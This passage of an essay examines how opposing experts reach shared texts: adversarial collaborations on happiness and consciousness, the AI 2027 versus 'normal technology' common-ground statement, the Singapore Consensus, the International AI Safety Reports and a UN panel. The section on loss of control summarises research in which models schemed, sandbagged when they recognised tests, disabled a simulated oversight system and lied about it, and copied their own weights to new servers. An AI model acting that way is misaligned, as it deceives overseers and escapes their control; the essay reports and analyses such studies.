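| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Above $100,000, the slopes for the 5th and 15th percentiles do not differ significantly from zero, while the other two are clearly positive. Near the top of the distribution, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which neither side had expected.

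Each side had made a mistake. Most people scored nearly perfectly on the yes-or-no questions, so Kahneman and Deaton had measured degrees of unhappiness and taken them for degrees of happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test, which can't rank healthy people because nearly all of them pass. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, where the flattening among the unhappy and the acceleration among the very happy offset each other.

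This narrowed the disagreement, because two people who had published contradictory claims ended up making the same claim. But neither had to give up his main finding, since the two patterns turned out to be compatible. Killingsworth and colleagues say they were lucky, and that social scientists can't usually expect results to fit so well.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium took on a harder dispute, about how brain activity produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex (at the front of the brain) playing a central role. According to integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. Its supporters think this network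 is mostly at the back of the brain.

Dehaene and Tononi signed the plan for the experiment, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The two sides agreed in advance what each theory predicted and which results would count as failures. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

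Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results:

| Question | Integrated information theory's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
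| How does the brain maintain an image? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex responded to the appearance but not, as predicted, to the disappearance |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialising in faces or objects, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory, and an exploratory one found brief links that fitted workspace theory better |

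Each theory failed a test that its own supporters had approved. Poor equipment is unlikely to explain the missing prefrontal response, because the electrodes detected such responses in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex reacted strongly when the same images appeared. Sparse electrode coverage could more easily explain the missing synchrony at the back of the brain, since only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

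Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity at the back of the brain, and workspace theorists emphasised the prefrontal response when an image appeared. Workspace theorists also published their own reading of the data, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They had also foreseen that a theory might survive bad results, because the experiment tested where in the brain each mechanism might be, not the mathematical core of either theory. A theorist could propose a different location for the mechanism and keep the core.

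Outside the project, the argument became more hostile. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate as acrimonious at times, with a low point in 2023. That September, a few months after the consortium announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the experiments had tested only side claims and that nobody could test the theory as a whole. The letter shows that researchers who think one of the theories isn't science can still reject a test that both camps agreed was fair. Because it came mainly from outsiders, it doesn't show that the participants' own views hardened.

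The only concession in 2023 came from Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory. He had bet the philosopher David Chalmers 25 years earlier that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness by 2023. Koch paid up, as Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* recounts, but he conceded only that the question was still open. The camps have continued to work together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

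Both projects had specific predictions. The happiness researchers also already had the data, and agreed on whose measure to trust and what each result would mean. The consciousness researchers had to collect new data over several years. They agreed on what would count against a prediction, but not on how much of a theory to reject if one of its predictions failed. People who disagree about AI catastrophe have vaguer predictions, less data, and less agreement on which measures to trust and what results would mean.

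### Eleven points of agreement about AI

In April 2025 two widely read pieces gave opposite accounts of where AI is going. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

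Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop that July, where they looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Researchers in the 2023 study had had much the same difficulty. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides agreed on, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

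Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do almost everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the 11 points and the disagreements noted alongside them in the text.

| Both sides signed | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
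| Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Whether it is likely to arrive within a decade |
| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing tests | How much such scores reveal about real work |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | How long such failures will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
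| Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls could contain superhuman AI |
| Today's AI must not control critical systems | Whether later systems might earn that trust |
| Developers should accept transparency rules and independent audits | None noted |
| Governments should build expertise on AI | None noted |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None noted |
| A secret, very rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would lead to superintelligence |

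The second point shows how opponents can agree on a sentence and still be far apart on the risk. Suppose both sides thought that strong AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrived within a decade, and that there was no risk otherwise. Someone who thought it had a 60% chance of arriving by then would put the overall risk at 12%, while someone who thought it had a 1% chance would put the risk at 0.2%. Their estimates would differ sixtyfold even though they agreed about what such a system might do.

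The text gives no probability of catastrophe from either side and leaves out some of their sharpest disputes. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side attacks six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Two of these are that people can set "speculative" risks apart and give them less attention, and that there is no need to prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. The 11 points cover neither dispute, although both bear directly on what a government should do about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

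One side's forecasts changed. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median forecasts for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. This brought them closer to the other side, but they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to the conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median. They expected humans to outperform AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and reported no change of view. The exchange therefore produced an agreed text, but neither side reported being persuaded by the other.

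Agreement between opponents doesn't make a prediction more reliable. The cautious side and the worried side both thought AI might match the best humans on all the leading tests by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the third version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on that version in November 2026, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. But both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of a conjecture in complexity theory open since the late 1970s. If such proofs count as new science, both sides were too conservative.

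### The Singapore Consensus

The joint texts from Singapore involved far more people and required less of them. In April 2025 the Singapore government brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). An eight-member committee, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote a first draft from existing research agendas and an international report commissioned by governments. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text over several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement.

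The published account of the process lists the participants but gives no rule for choosing them. They came from universities, AI companies, government institutes and civil society, and from China as well as the West. Some worked at organisations best known for warning about extinction, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others worked on harms that AI already causes. But people who think AI safety research is a waste of money would have had little reason to attend, so some of the agreement probably existed beforehand, as it did on the COVID-19 panel.

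The organisers also narrowed the subject by leaving out AI policy. The text groups technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It states that experts disagree about the chance of disaster. Some consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI within several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be severe.

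People who disagree this much can still agree on what to study, because research is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and one person puts its probability at 30% while another puts it at 0.1%. They consider a research project that would cut the risk by a thousandth of its size, and a pause in AI development that would halve the risk.

| Proposal | Cost | Expected benefit at 30% | Expected benefit at 0.1% |
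|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | $500,000 | $300 million | $1 million |
| Pause in development | $50 billion | $150 billion | $500 million |

Both people should support the research, although one expects 300 times as much benefit from it as the other. Only the more worried person should support the pause. The organisers left out policy, and so avoided most of the proposals on which people with different probabilities would make different decisions.

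People can also support the same project for different reasons. Those who disagree about whether models pose a threat can all want a better method of testing for dangerous abilities, because each side expects the results to support its view. Competing companies can share some of this work with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. A long list of priorities also rarely forces anyone to give something up. The organisers tried to include the topics that researchers suggested, so participants could sign the list without ranking their own field below another. Asking them to divide a fixed budget, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament did, would have been a stricter test.

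#### What changed in 2026

The steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) grew from eight members to 14, and all eight stayed on. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met in May. They made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth main area of research, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a separate report on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These changes to the agenda are not evidence that participants' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe moved closer together, because the organisers published no such estimates in either year.

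The section on loss of control also changed, and no longer says that experts disagree about its likelihood. The 2026 version describes "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. It still says that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control, and that assessing the danger is more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. But it doesn't mention that some experts considered the danger implausible a year earlier, or suggest that they have since changed their minds.

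### Joint action or a hidden dispute?

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the Singapore agency that helped to organise the 2025 meeting argue that a shared agenda gives countries a common language and helps them coordinate research and regulation, including in Southeast Asia, where fewer institutions work on AI safety. This is plausible, but they are judging their own project and give no example of a research programme that exists because of it. The 2026 participants warn that agreeing on research is not enough, because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and developers need stronger incentives to use them.

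The text by Kapoor and colleagues makes a more direct case for action because it covers policy. If people who expect superintelligence within a decade and people who don't both want independent audits and whistleblower protection, a legislator can support these measures without deciding who is right. In the comments on Asterisk, one reader thanked the writers for weakening the case of those who treat expert disagreement as a reason to abandon caution.

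Readers may mistake agreement on a measure that requires little sacrifice for agreement on the risk, and conclude either that everyone expects disaster or that nobody does. A legislator considering a measure that requires much more, such as limits on developing more powerful systems, needs to know the probabilities that these texts leave out. The word "consensus" in a title makes the mistake easier to make. Kapoor and colleagues guard against it better than the Singapore organisers did in 2026, because they print the remaining disagreements next to most of their agreements.

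Another reader asked the two sides which observable events in the next two or three years would most change their minds. The joint text doesn't answer this, but the two sides said they were working together on measures that would show early which of their two futures was arriving. Such measures would be useful only if both sides stated in advance what each result would mean, as Killingsworth and Kahneman were able to do and the consciousness theorists only partly did.

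## International scientific reports on AI, 2023 to 2026

The organisers in Singapore based their first draft partly on an international report that governments had already commissioned. In November 2023, about 30 countries agreed at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK, as host, asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK also provides the secretariat and has agreed to continue until the report has a long-term host (UK government, 2025).

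The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) took six months to produce. In it, 75 experts summarised research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 with 96 contributors. By the autumn a yearly report looked too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, so they issued two short updates, both titled *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The October update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new AI abilities and the resulting risks, and the November update (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 with more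 than 100 contributors.

### Who decides on the text

The British government took the IPCC as one of its models, according to a UK government press release, but it did not copy the IPCC's way of settling the wording. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) includes the rules of February 2024, which give the chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the text. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, on which the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) also have seats. The nominees include academics and government officials. The panel meets at least twice during the work on a report and comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects to the near-final version may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

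No government can therefore block a sentence, as IPCC delegates can. A panel member who thinks a line exaggerates can argue with Bengio and then ask for a footnote. This process is quicker and protects the writers from pressure from diplomats, but it tells readers less about whether governments accept the text. Governments that approve an IPCC summary have at least accepted its wording, whereas AI panel members have only had a chance to comment. Panel members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page, which may make some of them reluctant to put an objection in print.

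Readers can't infer much about the writers' beliefs from their names on the report either. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations read a combined draft. The writers used the comments "where appropriate". The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government, so a listed contributor could consider one of its claims badly wrong.

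Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence, because they had driven most of the recent progress in AI and done some of the research on its risks. By 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

The 2024 rules covered only the first two publications, though Bengio and colleagues describe much the same division of responsibility in the 2026 edition. One of the rules requires reports to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge where and why they disagree.

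### Loss of control, edition by edition

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio called the probability of losing control over AI "particularly contested" compared with that of several other risks. The table shows how the editions defined loss of control and described expert opinion about it.

| Edition | Definition of loss of control | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | Some find it "implausible", others "likely", and others see "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration" |
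| Full edition, January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Some find it "implausible", some "likely to occur", and some a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention" |
| First update, October 2025 | None | No camps; "significant uncertainty" about what laboratory findings mean for real use |
| Full edition, February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Some find it "implausible", others "sufficiently likely" to "merit attention" |

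The November 2025 update covered safeguards rather than the size of the risk. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the update's main finding was that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, although how well the frameworks worked remained uncertain.

All three main editions also recorded agreement that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but the evidence changed a good deal between editions. In 2024 much of the argument rested on mathematical models that predicted instrumental convergence in AI agents with randomly chosen goals. Bengio noted that developers don't choose goals at random, so it was unclear how far the models applied to real systems.

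By January 2025, an outside organisation that examined OpenAI's model o1 had found that it had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning the pursuit of a goal by evading human oversight. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a few experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave misleading answers, for example by doing worse than they could. The 2026 edition added that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to new servers.

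The same edition also contains plenty of evidence that supports sceptics. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, they lost track of long tasks, and they usually failed in basic ways or were caught when they misbehaved. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the systems of the time could not operate alone long enough to escape control, but that the length of tasks AI systems could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

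People on both sides can accept all these findings and still disagree about the risk, and the editions give different reasons for this. In 2024 the main reasons were different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the danger, and whether that would work. In 2025 Bengio stressed the difficulty of extrapolating from the evidence. The 2026 edition is more systematic and describes expert disagreement about each of three conditions for people to lose control. AI systems must become capable of undermining human control, have a tendency to do so, and operate somewhere that gives them the opportunity.

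Splitting the question this way shows how smaller disagreements can compound into a very large one. If a worried expert gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all three is 12.5%. For a sceptic who gives each 5%, it is 0.0125%. A tenfold difference on each condition thus becomes a thousandfold difference in the result. Bengio and colleagues put no probabilities on the three conditions, so readers can't tell which condition divides experts most.

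#### From three camps to two

The 2025 edition treated experts who considered loss of control likely as a separate group. The 2026 edition instead refers to experts who consider it likely enough to merit attention. This wording may simply combine two of the old groups, since it could cover both someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 60%. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that opinion became less extreme.

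Suppose the 2025 wording described nine experts, of whom three put the risk at 0.1%, three at 5% and three at 60%. The 2026 wording would be accurate after any of the following changes:

| What happened in between | Sceptical three | Middle three | Worried three | Full spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed their mind | 0.1% | 5% | 60% | 59.9 |
| The worried experts became less worried | 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 19.9 |
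| The middle group joined the worried experts | 0.1% | 60% | 60% | 59.9 |

Only the second row shows narrowing. In the third, the experts are more polarised than before, because nobody is left between the two extremes.

The earlier change from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" is just as hard to interpret, since it may reflect growing concern in the middle group or an editor's preference. The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2025, there had to be no clear path back, which arguably excluded an episode from which humanity could recover by a known but extremely expensive route. The 2026 definition includes such an episode. An expert could therefore have moved from one group to another without changing any belief about AI. The later *2026 Singapore Consensus*, which Bengio also helped to steer, left out the division of opinion.

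#### One recorded objection

The interim report ends with a page of "Differing views", all from one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He found the general tone "excessively negative". The text acknowledged that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and policymakers might then take less notice of the report. He also asked for more on AI's effects on education, democracy and the spread of information, and on the use of human rights assessments before companies release a system.

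Bengio may have responded to the first point. The introductory note to the 2025 edition adds that in most applications, most of the time, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. Seoighe was still on the panel for that edition, but neither it nor the 2026 edition lists a section of differing views in its table of contents. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the rules also allow objections in footnotes, and a member who has lost an argument may not bother to record the objection.

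### Effects on jobs

Researchers can observe the effects of AI on jobs every year, so this dispute should be easier to settle than the one about loss of control. In the interim report, some economists expected AI to transform the economy within ten years, and others expected no sudden change. The January 2025 edition kept the division but softened the first group's view, which was now that widespread automation and falling wages were "possible" within ten years.

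In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that overall employment and wages had changed little, although one study suggested that employment might be falling among young workers in occupations that use AI heavily. By February 2026 there was more evidence for both findings. Research from the United States and Denmark found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Several other studies found that employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022 among people at the start of their careers, but had held steady or risen among older workers.

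These results make it hard to claim that AI has had no effect on employment, or that it has already caused mass unemployment, but they do much less to settle the argument about the future. According to the 2026 edition, some economists predict modest effects, while others argue that wages and employment would fall significantly if AI came to outperform people at nearly all tasks. An economist in the first group could accept the second group's claim but doubt that AI will get that far. The edition attributes the disagreement partly to different views on whether AI will reach that level and whether new kinds of work will appear.

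All three main editions give the same estimate, that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Each edition attributes the figure to a single study, so repetition may make it look better confirmed than it is, as with the old range for climate sensitivity. The figure covers jobs that AI would improve as well as jobs it would eliminate.

News coverage can obscure such distinctions. Computer Weekly reported the 2026 edition's findings on inequality alongside a warning from the head of JPMorgan that rolling out AI rapidly would cause civil unrest unless governments and companies worked together to limit its effects on jobs.

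### The United Nations panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its members come from a wider range of countries than took part at Bletchley, including Russia, Iran, Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, and serve as individuals rather than for their governments.

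Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a more political procedure. An advisory council could amend the wording of reports and approve them, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus, and the reports would include notes of dissent. The Oxford researchers thought this appropriate because an AI panel would deal with questions well beyond the scope of a traditional scientific body. Such votes would have shown readers how many council members opposed a given sentence.

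The panel published its first product, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), in July 2026. Its members had full discretion over the content, and none has to endorse every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, presumably meaning that the agreement was not unanimous. Readers can't tell from this statement who disagreed, how many did, or about what. The disagreement could range from one member's objection to a minor point to many members' rejection of the treatment of catastrophic risk.

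The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but its summary covers more of the consensus. It states that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is growing. It adds that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A sceptic could accept all of this, because "may" is compatible with any probability above zero. The summary doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are, although Bengio and colleagues had described two opposing camps only five months earlier. It seems unlikely that this disagreement had since been resolved. The panel probably left it out because a short preliminary report had to cover many other topics, from child safety to the supply of computer chips.

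The panel sometimes handles conflicting evidence by reporting both results. It notes that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects in countries with different institutions. That may be right, but the 2026 edition of Bengio's report suggests that the difference may have as much to do with age as with country. The studies it cites from both countries find no effect on overall employment, and the losses appear among workers at the start of their careers.

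The report covers gaps in knowledge more thoroughly. It has a separate section on missing evidence, and an earlier section explains why it is hard to measure what AI can do. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and decide which results to share. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of public tests, whose answers they may have memorised. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Most of the evidence about AI's effects comes from rich countries and from research in English, so the panel knows least about many of its members' own countries.

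The UN report also shows how fast the evidence is changing. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by specialists. The UN panel later reported 45%. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the leading score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A statement about AI's limits could therefore be out of date within months, whether or not the experts who drafted it had agreed on it. The panel plans to update its report during the year and publish short briefs on particular subjects.

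### What the contributors believed

The UK government's rules for Bengio's report include no step for contributors to give their own estimates of the risk before or after drafting. The UN panel's statement of broad agreement describes only the end of its work and covers the findings as a whole rather than any probability. These reports therefore show that contributors agreed on a text, but cannot show that their beliefs converged.

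The descriptions of opposing camps don't fill the gap, because they summarise published research by experts in general, many of whom had no part in the report. The 2026 edition includes more forecasts than earlier editions, but takes them from research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Comparing contributors across editions would be difficult in any case, because the writing team keeps changing. Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the first two reports, and Clare and Prunkl took over for the 2026 edition.

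The contributors have made one direct statement about their own views. They wrote in the interim report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about AI's abilities, its risks and ways to reduce them, and repeated the sentence almost word for word eight months later, in the January 2025 edition. This is reasonable evidence that working together had not removed their disagreements, though it doesn't show how large those were. The introductory note to the 2026 edition omits the sentence, which could mean that the contributors had come to agree or, equally, that somebody shortened the note.

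Bengio recorded a change of mind that came from test results for OpenAI's model o3, not from the discussions. No draft or review meeting is known to have changed an expert's mind. OpenAI announced the results after the writers finished the January 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. In a note added before publication, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

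### Objections and replies

#### The chair and the writers

As chair, Bengio has final say over how the report describes a dispute in which he takes a side. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the 2025 edition cites that statement in its discussion of loss of control. He also founded LawZero, which is trying to build AI systems without goals of their own, and the 2026 edition lists research on such systems among the promising ways to prevent misalignment. A reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated could reasonably wonder whether another chair would have described the dispute the same way.

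In Bengio's defence, hardly anyone qualified to chair the reports would be neutral, and he recruited people who disagree with him. Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, has been a senior adviser since the interim report, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor joined the writers for the 2025 edition. The senior advisers have also included people who are much more worried about AI, such as Stuart Russell and, from 2025, Geoffrey Hinton. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer in 2026. In all three main editions, the summary of opinion on loss of control begins with those who find it implausible.

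This is a good answer to the charge that Bengio excluded his opponents, but a weaker answer to the charge that he had too much power over the result, because none of these people could overrule him. A better safeguard would be to have two chairs with opposing views on catastrophic risk and require both to approve the wording.

#### The treatment of sceptics

Sceptics might also object that their reasoning gets little space. The 2026 edition has one sentence on the arguments that catastrophic loss of control is implausible, either because AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2025 edition included more of the sceptics' case. For instance, it noted that some key mathematical results about power-seeking AI rely on the false assumption that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way,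 and that training with human feedback had already reduced some kinds of unwanted behaviour.

A chapter about a risk will naturally focus on how the harm could happen. Much of the evidence in the 2026 chapter, such as the failed attempts at long tasks, supports the sceptics, although the chapter doesn't name them. But listing a model's failures doesn't amount to an argument about the future. A sceptic who expects monitoring to work would want the chapter to set out and test that case, as it does the case for concern.

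Some critics of the focus on catastrophe care more about harm that AI already does, and the 2026 edition covers less of that harm. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks from the most advanced systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They reasoned that other bodies, including the UN panel, could deal with these broader concerns. The change makes the report more useful to readers interested in advanced AI. It also removes several subjects on which the contributors might have disagreed, and moves the report away from the broader social assessment that Seoighe had requested.

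#### Two bodies with the same members

At least five of the UN panel's 40 members have also worked on Bengio's report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Both groups use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the problem that governments may have to act before they have good evidence.

The UN panel justifies its existence by its global membership and permanent mandate, and says other assessments are limited in geography, subject matter or continuity. This is a fair reason to have two bodies, since a government that had no part in the Bletchley process may trust a UN panel more. But the two reports are not independent confirmation of each other. If the same chair and some of the same scientists call a risk serious in February and again in July, the second statement adds little evidence.

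#### American opposition

The United States took part in Bengio's report at first. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the interim report and the January 2025 edition, when 30 countries had nominated members. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 for the 2026 edition, and the United States is the one no longer on the list. American academics continued to write and advise, so the country's absence shows a change in the government's participation, not in American scientists' views.

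The American government objected to the UN panel, saying that governing AI was not the UN's business. The panel's defenders can answer that it doesn't govern anything, since its mandate is to provide evidence that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and that two of its members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, come from the United States. An opponent of international regulation might reply that a permanent scientific panel makes such regulation more likely, much as the IPCC's reports supported climate negotiations. This argument is about politics, so the panel's scientific findings could not settle it.

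American opposition may still affect the UN panel's scientific work. According to the panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Without American support, the panel may have as much trouble getting developers' test results as WHO's advisers had getting China's records on COVID-19.

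## Forecasts scored and repeated, 2025 and 2026

Test results for o3 changed Bengio's mind about AI, and events may have changed other experts' minds too. By 2025 researchers could check this by scoring the forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had come due, and by repeating questions to a large panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute had begun to survey every month.

### Scoring the 2022 tournament

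By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. (The total apparently counts each date in the 59 main questions separately.) The biggest surprises concerned AI. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four results that AI systems later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
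|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This is fairly weak evidence in the experts' favour, because all four results depended on AI models improving faster than people expected, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all four. Counted as a single surprise, the results were only about two and a half times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but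 that calculation treats the results as independent.

Forecasts about climate technology, by contrast, overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts again expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but this time they were less accurate. Specialists may simply tend to expect quick progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is quick.

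Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

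The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Readers therefore can't use that accuracy to choose between the experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

One figure may still be better than the other, because questions about events that nearly everybody thought unlikely don't separate good forecasters from bad ones very well. More importantly, the groups had disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about what would happen afterwards, and a mathematics medal is evidence only about what AI can do. A superforecaster can conclude from the medal that AI is improving faster than expected and still believe that people would contain any damage. The success of the trend rule doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because a sceptic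 can apply the rule to human survival and a worried expert can apply it to AI's abilities.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This question also mainly tests beliefs about AI's abilities.

### A panel that keeps answering

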